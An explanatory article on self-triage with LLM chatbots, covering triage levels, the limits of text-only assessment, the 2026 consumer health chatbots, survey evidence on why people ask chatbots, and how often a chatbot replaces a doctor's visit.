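# Asking a chatbot instead of a doctor: convenience, cost and the limits of self-triage with large language models

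## Self-triage before and after chatbots

Self-triage is a layperson's own decision on whether, where and how soon to seek care for symptoms. Hospital staff triage arriving patients by urgency, but in self-triage the patient, or a parent or partner, judges the urgency at home, usually without medical training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, describe a habit that has spread with the internet and is now moving from websites to chatbots. A chatbot here means a conversational program, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, that runs on a large language model (LLM), which is software that has learned from very large amounts of text how to write a fitting reply to whatever the user types. Many people with a seemingly minor complaint now ask a chatbot about it before they see a clinician, and some do so instead of seeing one, often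 to find out whether the complaint really is minor.

### Where a cough can lead

In most rich countries, an otherwise healthy adult who wakes up with a cough has at least seven options. Each is a disposition, meaning the level of care that someone chooses or an adviser recommends.

| Disposition | What the person gets | A cough that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care at home | Rest, fluids and time | Three days old, with a runny nose and easy breathing |
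| Pharmacist | Advice on medicines, including those the person already takes | Dry and tickly, in someone unsure which remedy is safe with their tablets |
| Online consultation | A clinician's questions by video or message, perhaps a prescription | Lingering two weeks after a cold |
| Routine appointment | An examination within days or weeks, and referral if necessary | Still there after more than three weeks |
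| Urgent care | An examination the same day, often with an X-ray on site | With a fever that went away and came back |
| Emergency department | Monitoring, blood tests, scans, a hospital bed | With blood, or with sharp chest pain |
| Ambulance | Treatment on the spot and on the way | With too little breath to finish a sentence |

The right-hand column is only a rough guide. A cough in a newborn or someone having chemotherapy belongs further down the table than the same cough in a healthy forty-year-old. Some drugs for high blood pressure cause a dry cough, so a new prescription can matter more than anything about the cough itself.

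Under-triage means choosing or advising less urgent care than the condition needs, and over-triage means choosing or advising more. Nobody knows for certain what the condition needs when the decision is made, so researchers ask doctors to decide the correct level of care for each test case in advance.

Under-triage mostly harms the patient. Pneumonia that a doctor could have treated with tablets on Monday may need hospital care by Thursday. Over-triage affects more people. The patient loses an afternoon, may face a bill and may undergo tests that carry small risks, while other patients wait longer. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 40% of visits to US emergency departments are medically nonurgent, and they link such visits to longer waits for real emergencies and to exhausted doctors. But a visit that looks nonurgent after a doctor has ruled out the dangerous causes may still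 have been a sensible choice for a person who could not rule them out at home.

Because most coughs are harmless, a single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter. Suppose that 1,000 people have a new cough and ten of them have pneumonia that needs treatment the same day. A tool that tells everyone to stay at home is right for 990 people, so it is 99% accurate, but it misses every case of pneumonia. A more cautious tool might send all ten to a doctor, along with 100 people who did not need to go. It is only 90% accurate but much safer. Health systems make different judgements, based on values and budgets, about how many needless visits are worth accepting to catch one case of pneumonia early.

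### What an examination adds

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that history-taking, the doctor's interview with the patient, provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses. The doctor typically asks when the symptom began, where it is, what it feels like, how bad it is, what makes it better or worse and what else came with it. If the interview provides that much of the information, a program that works only with words has access to much of what a doctor uses to make a diagnosis.

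But the estimates, the oldest of which dates from 1975, describe interviews by trained clinicians, who know what to ask and notice when an answer doesn't fit. They also concern diagnosis, while self-triage is about urgency. One person with pneumonia can recover at home while another needs oxygen within the hour, and the symptoms they type may hardly differ.

An examination can quickly reveal signs of illness that a patient might not report. A doctor sees the patient's colour and effort of breathing before either of them speaks, then checks temperature, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen. A healthy adult at rest takes about 12 to 20 breaths a minute. Someone taking 30 may be seriously ill and still describe the problem as a bad cough, since few people count their own breaths. Through a stethoscope, the doctor can hear crackling over one part of a lung. Touch matters more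 for other complaints, such as a sore belly, where pressing can reveal rigid muscles. Later, a chest X-ray can show pneumonia that the doctor missed with the stethoscope.

Clinicians also watch how symptoms change over time. Appendicitis often starts as a vague ache around the navel and moves to the lower right side of the belly over the following hours, so a doctor who is unsure may keep the patient in and examine the belly again later. If the doctor sends the patient home, the next best option is safety-netting, which means telling the patient which changes to watch for, by when, and what to do if they occur. A chatbot can write the same instructions, but it can perform neither the first examination nor the second.

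An online consultation with a human clinician has many of these gaps too. On video, the clinician can see the patient's colour and breathing but can't listen to their chest with a stethoscope, and often has no reliable vital signs. So for any given complaint, a chatbot should be compared with the kind of consultation it would replace.

### Nurse lines, search engines and symptom checkers

Before the internet, family medical guides already helped readers triage themselves with flowcharts for common symptoms. Liu and colleagues took 100 of these flowcharts from the American Medical Association's guide. The reader finds the chart for, say, abdominal pain in adults and answers yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a recommendation, such as self-care, a primary care appointment or emergency evaluation. One weakness is that the reader must first pick the right chart,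 and a person with both chest pain and shortness of breath could reasonably choose either of two.

Telephone nurse lines follow much the same procedure, with a nurse in charge. England's NHS Direct, which opened in 1998, let callers describe a problem to a nurse, who worked through structured questions on a screen and then recommended what to do next. The nurse could depart from the script, ask a caller to repeat something, or hear that the caller was gasping. Such lines cost money to staff, and callers wait at busy times.

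With web search, people no longer had to wait for advice, but they also no longer had a nurse to help them. Liu and colleagues cite US government figures that 58.5% of adults looked for health information online in the second half of 2022. A search engine returns pages about diseases, and the person has to work out which page describes their own case. Someone who types "cough" and "chest pain" will find pages on both a strained muscle and a clot in the lung, with little to indicate which is more likely given their age and medical history.

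Symptom checkers were an attempt to do that matching automatically. Typically, the user picks symptoms from a menu and answers fixed questions, and the program returns a list of possible conditions, often with triage advice. In the best-known early test, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (2015), Semigran and colleagues ran 45 vignettes, or short written patient cases, through 23 of these programs. The correct diagnosis came first in 34% of the evaluations. Triage advice was appropriate in 57%, ranging from 80% for emergencies to 33% for cases that needed only self-care. Every triage error in a self-care case means recommending too much care, so the programs over-triaged heavily, though they also missed about one emergency in five.

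Later reviews did not find much better results. Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checkers*, found that the top diagnosis was correct in 19% to 38% of cases, depending on the study, and that triage accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. Breda and colleagues, summarizing the same literature, put the diagnostic accuracy of traditional checkers at 20–40%. A tool can do better on triage than on diagnosis because different conditions often call for the same level of care. For example, it makes little immediate difference which cold virus is causing a mild cough. The wide range in triage accuracy is the more troubling finding, because members of the public can't easily tell which checkers are near the top of it and which are near the bottom.

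### How a chatbot differs

Chatbot users type into an empty box instead of choosing from a menu. A user can write that their cough is worse at night, that the neighbour's child has whooping cough and that they fly to Spain on Friday, and the reply can address all of it. In the same conversation, they can ask what a word on a prescription label means. Symptom checkers could do none of this, and Liu and colleagues complain that users also needed a fair amount of medical understanding to use them.

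What the user gives up is the fixed list of questions. A flowchart for chest pain puts the question about breathlessness to every reader. With a chatbot, that question appears only if the model happens to generate it, and otherwise the conversation goes where the user takes it. Breda and colleagues, who work at Google, call this a "user-guided" discussion and describe it as the default in most consumer LLMs. A person who does not know that a swollen calf has anything to do with a cough will not mention the calf. (A clot that forms in the leg can travel to the lung.)

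A general chatbot also has no fixed triage rules. In a rule-based checker, someone has written down which combinations of answers lead to the emergency department, and a doctor who disagrees can find that rule and change it. An LLM's advice comes from patterns spread across an enormous number of numerical settings, with no separate rule for chest pain plus breathlessness. Liu and colleagues object that clinicians therefore cannot easily audit the advice before it reaches the public. They also found chatbots prone to vague answers and invented facts. The models have changed a good deal since that paper appeared in 2025, though the difficulty of auditing them has changed less. Every path through a flowchart also ends in advice on whether and where to seek care, whereas a chatbot can produce a clear and accurate page about coughs without telling the reader whether to see anyone.

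### The health products of 2026

In 2026 the companies behind the large chatbots began adding health features. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced the first of the big launches on 7 January. ChatGPT Health was a separate space inside ChatGPT, with its own memory, where users could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health and ask about their own results. OpenAI opened a waitlist, admitted only a small group at first, and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested it almost immediately and reported that it under-triaged more than half of true emergencies.

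The separate space did not remain the main design. Among people with access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced a wider release on 23 July. Not all of these conversations concerned symptoms; the company's examples include planning a meal around an allergy. The July version went to US adults on free and paid plans, and ChatGPT could draw on connected records in any conversation with the user's permission. OpenAI also said that the model on its free plan had become better at recognising when a user may need urgent care and at asking for missing context. The company measured these improvements in its own evaluations, in which physicians write the criteria for a good answer.

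At the start of December 2026 the product was still limited to the United States. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, lists web, iPhone, Android and desktop versions, with the last two still rolling out, and describes a parental control for linked teen accounts. In July OpenAI ruled out training its models on any conversation that used connected health data, whatever the user's settings. The December terms still exclude the synced records from training, but whether conversations about them are used now depends on the user's general settings.

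Microsoft followed OpenAI in March. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) presented a similar separate space within the Copilot assistant, also with a waitlist and for US adults. It can take in records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and other providers, as well as readings from wearable devices, and users can search for doctors by specialty, location and insurance. Microsoft later replaced the waitlist with a preview for people who pay for a personal Microsoft 365 plan. It announced the change in *Copilot Health*, which promises follow-up questions as part of the service. In August the product was still a preview and had no Android version. *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data* (Nolan, 2026) described Microsoft as joining OpenAI and Anthropic in a race to become the "front door" of consumer healthcare. *Apple launches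 an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (ABC News, 2026) reported Apple's more cautious entry in mid-November, a chatbot inside a research-study app that the company says will draw only on trusted medical research.

Connecting a chatbot to a user's health records and wearables supplies some of the information that an examination would. A list of current medicines could point to a blood pressure tablet as the cause of a dry cough, and a watch records the pulse. Breda and colleagues found that influenza was associated with marked shifts in wearable readings (odds ratio above 7), but they identified influenza by their own AI system's top diagnosis, not by a laboratory test. Records also mostly describe earlier visits, and watches don't capture lung sounds.

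Both OpenAI and Microsoft state that their products are not for diagnosis or treatment, but a disposition, meaning advice on what kind of care to seek and how urgently, is strictly speaking neither. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* gives "what kind of care to look for" as an example of a question to bring, and OpenAI says that its work with physicians shaped how urgently ChatGPT Health encourages people to see a clinician. Anyone can also describe a symptom such as a cough in the ordinary ChatGPT chat box, which more than 300 million people a week use for health questions, without connecting any records.

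## Why people ask a chatbot first

Four surveys that pollsters ran between October 2025 and June 2026 give better evidence of why people ask chatbots about health than OpenAI's count of weekly users, which combines many countries and doesn't record reasons. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report for the Pew Research Center that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. KFF (2026), a nonprofit that studies health policy, found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), based on a survey run with the polling company Gallup, gives a lower figure of one in four. In the UK, 866 of the 2,093 adults surveyed for King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), or about 41%, had used a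 chatbot for health advice or mental health support.

| Survey | Dates | Sample | What counts as use | Share | Whose reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults from Pew's standing panel | "Ever" using a chatbot for any of eight listed reasons | 34% | All adults |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 US adults, online and by phone | Seeking physical or mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% | 458 users (margin of error ±6 points) |
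| West Health | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 US adults, online and by post | Having used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% | Users in the past 30 days |
| King's College London | 24–30 March 2026 | 2,093 UK adults from an online panel | Having used a chatbot for health advice or mental health support | 41% | 866 users, each picking a top three |

The estimates differ partly because the lowest is also the oldest. Question wording matters too. In an earlier Pew poll, summarised in the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026), only 22% of Americans said they had used chatbots to gather health information. Someone who once pasted a blood test result into a chatbot may not count that as gathering health information, but would probably say yes if asked about lab results. Chatbots and search engines have also become harder to tell apart. *Americans Turning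 to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese), Gallup's account of its own survey, reports that 61% named general chatbots among the tools they used for health and 55% named AI built into web search, such as Google's summaries.

It is safer to measure growth by comparing polls from the same organisation. A later KFF poll (2026) of 2,480 adults in May found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Most people still use it occasionally or never, and far more consult a professional. In the earlier KFF poll, 80% had sought health information or advice from one in the past year.

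### The full price of a visit

When Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Mesquite, Texas, has a question about a symptom from her weight-loss injections, she asks ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor, as Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, report. A call to a doctor's office may be free, but it can mean ten minutes on hold and an appointment next week. Economists add the value of a customer's time to the money that changes hands and call the total the full price. For a medical visit, two more costs belong in the sum:

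full price = fee + (hours lost × value of an hour) + cost of the delay + cost of embarrassment or dismissal

Suppose someone earns $20 an hour, pays $30 to see a doctor and spends three hours on travel, the waiting room and the appointment. The visit costs them $90, including $60 of their time, without counting any delay or embarrassment. Reading a chatbot's reply takes two minutes, worth about 70 cents. If the reply has an even chance of making the visit unnecessary, asking first saves about $45 on average. Even a 1% chance saves about 90 cents on average, slightly more than the reading time is worth, so people have good reason to ask a chatbot first even if they fully expect to see a doctor.

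The calculation so far leaves out wrong answers. Suppose one reply in a thousand leads someone to stay at home and suffer harm valued at $50,000. That adds $50 to the average cost of asking, more than the $45 saved. Users notice the saving every time, but most will never be harmed, so they can learn little from their own experience about whether asking is worthwhile.

The table below groups users' reasons by which burden of seeing a doctor they want to avoid. The surveys used different question formats, so the figures are better compared within a column than across a row. West Health asked for a yes or no to each of twelve reasons, KFF's figures cover only "major" reasons, and King's College London let people choose three.

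| Part of the price | West Health (US) | KFF (US) | King's College London (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Did not want to pay 27%; could not pay 14% | Could not afford a provider 19% | Private care costs too much 11% |
| Time and opening hours | Wanted answers quickly 71%; wanted help outside business hours 42%; no time to make an appointment 21% | Wanted quick or immediate information or support 65% | More convenient or easier to access 46% |
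| Delay, or no doctor at all | Could not access a doctor or provider 16% | No regular provider, or no appointment to be had 18% | Waiting too long for NHS services 25% |
| Embarrassment or dismissal | Had felt dismissed or ignored 21%; too embarrassed to talk to a person 18% | More comfortable looking things up privately 36% | Wanted anonymity 25%; uncomfortable with a professional 10% |
| None of these | Wanted additional information 71%; curious about the AI 67% | Test results arrived before a provider could discuss them 28% | Curious about the AI 45%; more information from AI 24% |

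Cost matters less than readers of US health news might expect, though the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. About twice as many West Health respondents were unwilling to pay as were unable to. Kikuchi and colleagues asked about a weaker motive, getting health information "at little to no cost", and 22% of all adults said yes, or about 65% of chatbot health users. That group may include people who like free answers but could easily afford a doctor.

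Opening hours seem to be a bigger obstacle than the effort of booking, since twice as many people cite them. Travel isn't among the reported reasons, so the surveys can't show how much it matters to someone who lives an hour from a clinic. A long wait also makes the visit less useful, because a three-day-old cough will probably have cleared up before an appointment two weeks away.

Embarrassment is easy to underrate as a reason to ask a chatbot first, because people are embarrassed about different things. In the Pew survey, 18% of adults, or about half of chatbot health users, said they used chatbots for information they were uncomfortable talking about. Patients whose doctor once dismissed a real problem have another reason, since they will expect the next visit to be unpleasant too. Chatbots carry a privacy risk, however. KFF found that 41% of users had uploaded personal medical information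 such as test results, and that 65% of those who had done so were concerned about its privacy.

### What early users preferred about it

Interviews can show how one person weighs these considerations against each other, which survey percentages can't. For *Understanding The Concerns and Choices of The Public* (2024), Xiao, Zhou and colleagues used Zoom to interview 17 people who had already asked LLMs about health. All 17 were in their twenties, 11 were students, and all but one lived in the United States. The researchers recruited 12 of them through WeChat and Twitter and found the other five among their own contacts. The study therefore describes why keen early users liked chatbots, but it can't show how common their views were.

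The participants found a chatbot quicker and more convenient than either a clinic or an online consultation. An in-person appointment cost money and took a lot of time. An online consultation saved the journey, but patients might still have to wait for a doctor to come online, which they did not have to do with a chatbot.

Participants preferred ChatGPT to search engines mostly because it meant less reading. One described having to judge whether each Google result was relevant, while ChatGPT gave a direct answer. Another had stopped using search engines altogether. Many also trusted ChatGPT on health because it had helped them with coursework. That is a weak reason to trust it, because a student who gets a homework problem wrong usually finds out when it is marked, but someone who gets poor advice about a cough may recover anyway and never learn that the advice was poor. The few participants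 with a background in medicine or biology were more sceptical. One, a student of animal medicine, had checked a confusing answer against a medical manual and found it wrong.

Xiao and colleagues also surveyed 214 people who looked for health information online, recruiting them through social media between December 2023 and March 2024. Almost all of them (97%) still used search engines, but 78% had used LLMs, and 144 of the 166 LLM users had checked the answers against other sources. Everyone in the interviews said they would go to a hospital if they felt their condition was serious and needed an examination, so they let convenience decide only when the complaint seemed minor.

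### Income and age

In the Pew survey, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, against 33% of middle-income and 28% of lower-income adults. But poorer users are more likely to say that cost was a reason. Among recent users in the West Health survey, 32% of people earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. KFF found that 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 named cost as a major reason, against 19% of users overall.

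Both things can be true, because the first set of percentages describes everyone in an income group and the second describes only those who already use AI. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate for each income group as a whole. If 28% of poorer adults use chatbots for health and 32% of those do so because they can't pay, that is about 9% of all poorer adults. For richer adults, 48% times 2% is about 1%. Users with other reasons make up about 19% of the poorer group and 47% of the richer one. The income bands differ between the surveys, so these figures are approximate, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if they were off by a good deal.

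Better-off people use chatbots more for everything, which partly explains their use of chatbots for health. Kikuchi and colleagues note that health use follows much the same demographic pattern as chatbot use in general. College graduates are nearly twice as likely to be chatbot health users as those with no education beyond high school (44% against 23%). The gap is wider by attitude, with a share of 60% among adults who are more excited than concerned about AI and 21% among those who are more concerned. Pew's list of reasons also includes learning more about a doctor's diagnosis and understanding lab results, and people who can't afford a doctor have fewer of both to ask about.

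The income gap may be smaller among regular users. In its May poll, KFF found that about three in ten adults across income and education groups used AI for health at least monthly.

Age complicates the picture because young adults tend to have lower incomes yet use chatbots more. Pew's figure falls from 44% among adults under 30 to 17% among those aged 65 and over. Young users are also the most likely to lack a doctor. In the first KFF poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and older. Cost was a major reason for 29% and 12%, respectively. These groups are small, since the whole poll had only 458 users, but the 32-point gap in access is hard to attribute to chance. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much of it comes from youth itself and how much from low income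 and lack of insurance.

### Where the fee is zero

Patients in the UK don't pay to see a GP, or family doctor. If fees were the main reason for asking a chatbot, Britons should do it much less than Americans, but the King's College London figures don't show that. Those figures may overstate British use somewhat, since people on online panels are comfortable online, and they include mental health support. But 72% of the UK sample had used a chatbot for any purpose, and Raynes and Maese report that roughly 70% in the United States had used an AI tool or chatbot, so the two populations are probably not very different.

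A quarter of British users put long waits for NHS services among their top three reasons for asking a chatbot, more than twice as many as named the cost of private care. Some 39% were unsure whether their concern was serious enough for a GP. Because each person could choose only three reasons, waiting may matter to more than 25% of users.

For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 Chinese adults between August 2025 and January 2026. Two-thirds were aged 25 or under, and most lived in cities. Their reasons for turning to AI included long waits, distance, cost, difficulty getting leave from work and embarrassment about sensitive symptoms. They typically used it when a symptom was worrying but not clearly urgent, or when it came on at night. One person with a sudden toothache late in the evening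 asked AI about it and saw a dentist the next day.

The effort of working out where to go also comes up in the Chinese interviews, though it hardly features in the US and UK surveys. Patients at a large Chinese hospital often have to choose a department themselves, and some participants used AI to pick one and to find out which tests to expect. Ding and Wang conclude that people saw AI as an easy first step and not as a replacement for care. Their follow-up survey of 546 people included only people who had also seen a health professional in the previous six months, so it can't confirm this for the general public.

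Company figures suggest heavy use outside China's biggest cities. Ant Afu, a health app from the company behind Alipay, has more than 15 million monthly users, about 55% of them in third-tier cities or smaller places, according to Yicai Global's *Ant Afu Has Become China's Top AI Health Management App*. China Daily, which calls the app AQ, gives a more recent figure of over 10 million consultations a day and links the app's growth in smaller cities and rural areas to scarce specialists and long journeys. That explanation is plausible, but most of China's population lives in such places, so the 55% share doesn't show that people there are especially likely to use the app.

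A much larger Chinese study points the other way. *Health equity and public acceptance of large language models in healthcare* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 35,861 adults in 150 cities from the summer of 2024. After reading a short description of LLMs, respondents rated their acceptance of them in healthcare from 0 to 100, and the average was 64.3. Acceptance rose with perceived social status, by 0.19 standard deviations for each standard deviation of status. It was slightly lower among people who had trouble paying medical bills so, as in the Pew survey, the people with the most to gain from free advice were not the most eager for it. The ratings reflect willingness to accept LLMs in healthcare generally and don't measure how many people ask a chatbot at home.

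### Is it a symptom of poor access?

Many doctors see the habit as a sign of problems in the health system. In "Why patients ask the chatbot first", a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* from July 2026, Robert Shpiner of the University of California, Los Angeles argues that warnings about inaccurate chatbots are correct but don't explain why people want them. Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026) quotes his explanation that the attraction is "not that the tool is wise but that it is available." In the accompanying interview, Shpiner describes the alternative as recorded messages, menus, time on hold, and then an appointment in a week. KevinMD's *3 fixes for primary care access in the ChatGPT era* (2026), an opinion piece for clinicians, calls AI self-diagnosis "an access story" and not a technology story.

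Part of Shpiner's argument is that the practical side of care, such as getting an appointment or a reply to a message, builds or destroys trust. Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust*, which summarises the commentary, also cites a survey in which 71.5% of US adults had a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals in April 2020, but only 40.1% did by January 2024. ChatGPT existed for only the last 14 months of that period, so chatbots can hardly have caused most of the decline. It is harder to say whether the decline drove people to chatbots, and Shpiner doesn't claim a simple link.

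Poor access to doctors seems to be only part of the explanation. In the two US surveys that asked about access directly, fewer than one in five users said that they couldn't reach a doctor or had no regular one, while 67% in the West Health survey were curious about what the AI would say. Upper-income adults are the heaviest users in the Pew survey, though they would be among the lightest if poor access were the main reason. Access problems also lead some people to social media. When KFF asked people why they used it for health information, 17% gave the lack of a regular provider or the cost of one as a major reason, about the same as for AI.

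The growth in AI use probably owes more to a new and much better tool than to worsening access to care. West Health (2026) reported in June that 49% of Americans could consistently afford care and medicines, the lowest level since its index began in 2021, after 2.8 million people lost that ability in a year. But monthly AI use rose from 17% to 29% of adults in two years, an increase of about 30 million people. The tool may still be meeting a need that had gone unmet for years.

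However, reasons that look like convenience often involve difficulty getting care. The convenience answer in the British survey gave "available immediately, no appointment needed" as its example, so a patient who had given up on getting an appointment could reasonably have chosen it. Someone who wants a quick answer at eleven at night turns to a chatbot partly because no clinic is open. Trust figures also support Shpiner's point about availability. In the West Health survey, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information and a third distrusted it, even though all of them had used it within the past month.

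The access argument fits many users under 30 and many on low incomes, but it does little to explain why a well-insured graduate asks about a lab result. In Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*, the kidney specialist Heedeok Han suggests that patients might turn to online resources less often if they could reach medical teams more easily. A survey could test this by asking users whether they would still have gone to the chatbot if a doctor had been free to talk within the hour, but none of the four surveys reports an answer to that question.

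## How often a chatbot replaces a visit

Suppose four people with the same cough ask ChatGPT about it. Ana is seeing a doctor in two days and wants to know what to ask. Ben saw a doctor that morning and has forgotten how to use the inhaler. Carla never sees a doctor about a cough. Only Dev drops a plan to call the clinic, after reading that a cough can last weeks longer than a cold.

Substitution means using a chatbot in place of a consultation that would otherwise have happened, and only Dev did this. Ana and Ben used a chatbot in addition to a visit, and Carla used one but would not have had a visit anyway. Headlines about people using chatbots "instead of" doctors could refer to either Carla or Dev.

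### What the surveys counted

Many people ask a chatbot around the time of a doctor's visit. Among adults who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% told West Health that one reason was to research before seeing a doctor, and 56% said it was to research afterwards. But these figures don't count visits. In West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information (last 30 days)*, the option for research beforehand is worded "I prefer to research on my own before seeing a doctor", and someone who hasn't seen a doctor for a year can still have that preference.

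The same survey asked about substitution separately. In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, the yes-or-no question is whether, because of information or advice from AI, recent users had not gone to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen". Fourteen percent answered yes. According to West Health's press release, 84% still saw a provider, but this is probably just the share who answered no. Carla, who saw nobody, would also answer no. If 84% had really seen a provider, that would be remarkably high for a single month, since only 80% of adults in KFF's poll had sought health information or advice from a professional in a whole year.

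KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a much larger number: 42% of those who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional. Some of them had nothing to follow up. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, an analysis by a policy group, notes that the poll did not ask why people did not follow up. For 41% of users, a major reason for asking AI was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider, and it is hard to say whether someone who was undecided and then stayed at home skipped a visit.

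King's College London reported that 21% of the 1,498 people who had used a chatbot for any purpose had used one for health advice instead of contacting a GP or other NHS service. That is 15% of all UK adults, compared with 25% who had used one in addition to contacting the NHS. Of the 866 people who had used one for health advice or mental health support, the same share, 21%, had decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said. That is about 9% of all adults.

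| Survey | What people reported | Period | Who answered | Share of them | Rough share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health (US) | Did not see a provider they would otherwise have seen, because of AI advice | Past 30 days | 2,407 recent users | 14% | 4–6% |
| KFF (US) | Did not follow up with a professional | Past year | People who had asked AI about physical health | 42% | 12% |
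| King's College London (UK) | Used a chatbot instead of a GP or other NHS service | Ever | 1,498 chatbot users | 21% | 15% |
| King's College London (UK) | Decided against professional advice because of something a chatbot said | Ever | 866 users for health or mental health | 21% | 9% |

The surveys count different people over different periods, so their numbers can differ without contradicting one another. Carla belongs in KFF's 12% but not among West Health's skipped visits. In the British survey she could truthfully say that she asked a chatbot instead of a GP, even though no chatbot persuaded her not to go. The same is true of someone who had already given up on getting an appointment.

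The American figure of 4–6% a month is hard to reconcile with the British figure of 9%, which covers any time in the past. If different adults skipped a visit each month, the American total would pass 9% within three months. Perhaps the same people skip visits repeatedly, or Americans skip more of them. Some respondents may also have counted an older episode as falling within the past 30 days, a common mistake in surveys.

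### Nine million or fourteen million

West Health estimates that its 14% represents roughly 14 million American adults. In the same press release, it reports that 66 million have used AI for health information or advice, but 14% of that is about 9 million. The percentage would have to apply to about 100 million people to give 14 million.

Neither the press release nor the article by Raynes and Maese gives the denominator, but other results from the survey suggest it was recent users. According to West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, 23% of all adults and 58% of recent users had asked AI about physical symptoms in the past 30 days. If both figures are right, recent users make up about 40% of adults (0.23 ÷ 0.58), or some 105 million people, and 14% of them is nearly 15 million. The figures for nutrition and exercise, 24% and 59%, give almost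 the same result. Of the 5,660 people in the sample, 2,407 (43%) answered the question about skipped visits, which is also close to the estimated share of recent users.

So the projection was probably calculated correctly, but from a larger group than the 66 million in the headline. It also means that more people had used AI for health in the past month (40%) than had ever used it (25%), which is possible only if respondents understood the two questions differently, as seems to have happened with Pew's two polls.

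Fourteen million a month is still hard to believe. At that rate, Americans would skip at least 168 million visits a year. Heumann and Steinhubl (2025), in *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms*, estimate that cough, sore throat and stomach pain accounted for about 56 million US outpatient visits in 2019, a third as many. The comparison is rough, because a "healthcare provider" can also be a dentist or a therapist. But a loss of that size should be easy to see in appointment records and insurance payments.

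### What people did with the answers

Chatbots also send people to doctors. In the King's College London survey, 76% of health users said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice at some point. Some of them would not have gone otherwise, and a count of skipped visits omits those extra visits.

eMarketer's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* reports a poll by eHealth, a company that sells health insurance online, which counted both directions. The advice led 37% of AI health users not to get care and 30% to get it, while 27% said it changed nothing. A company poll is weak evidence, and its 37% is well above the 14% and 21% who reported something similar in the West Health and British surveys. The near balance is more interesting than either number. Heumann and Steinhubl cite earlier research on web searches with a similar split, in which about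 40% of people typically felt reassured after looking up their health online and about 30% felt more worried. If chatbots have anything like this effect, the net fall in visits is much smaller than the number of visits people skip.

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, about what they had done with health information from different sources. Of the 63 who had used LLM chatbots for health, 30 followed the advice and 12 cross-checked it. With so few users, sampling error alone could shift the share who followed the advice by about 12 percentage points either way, and paid online workers are not typical of the public.

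People acted on chatbot answers less often than on answers from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, and they also checked them less often. Perhaps many of the questions were asked out of idle curiosity. The checking rate is far below that in Xiao and colleagues' survey, where most LLM users had compared answers with other sources, though people who answer a researcher's call on social media may be unusually careful. Neither survey measured how often a chatbot replaced a visit. Since chatbots often recommend seeing a doctor, some of the 30 people who followed the advice may have booked an appointment as a result.

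### The visit that would have happened

Dev could be wrong about what he would have done. People who plan to call a clinic in the morning often don't, because the cough has eased or the line is busy. He would tell a pollster that he skipped a visit because of ChatGPT, when he might have skipped it anyway. People can just as easily make the opposite mistake. A woman who reads a reassuring reply and forgets about her cough may not remember three weeks later that she had considered seeing a doctor.

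If people are asked about their plans before they see the advice, they don't have to recall those plans later. Cheng (2026), writing for the website *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of how patients' intentions changed after they used an AI symptom-assessment tool, and what care they then received. Patients became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of care. But patients may not do what they intend, and they can change their minds for reasons unrelated to the tool.

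A better test would compare people who have a chatbot with similar people who don't, using records such as insurance claims, which don't depend on anyone's memory and show almost every visit an insurer paid for, including visits to a different clinic. Simply comparing users with non-users would mislead because users are younger and often healthier. Researchers therefore look for events that give only some people access to a chatbot, for reasons unrelated to their health.

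A staggered launch could help measure how often a chatbot replaces a visit. If OpenAI had admitted people from the ChatGPT Health waitlist at random and linked their accounts to insurance claims with their permission, researchers could have compared visits between those admitted and those still waiting. The difference would have measured only the effect of the extra features, since everyone on the waitlist could still use ordinary ChatGPT. Outages could also help, because calls to nurse lines should rise during an outage if a chatbot normally replaces them, but outages are usually short and users can switch to a rival.

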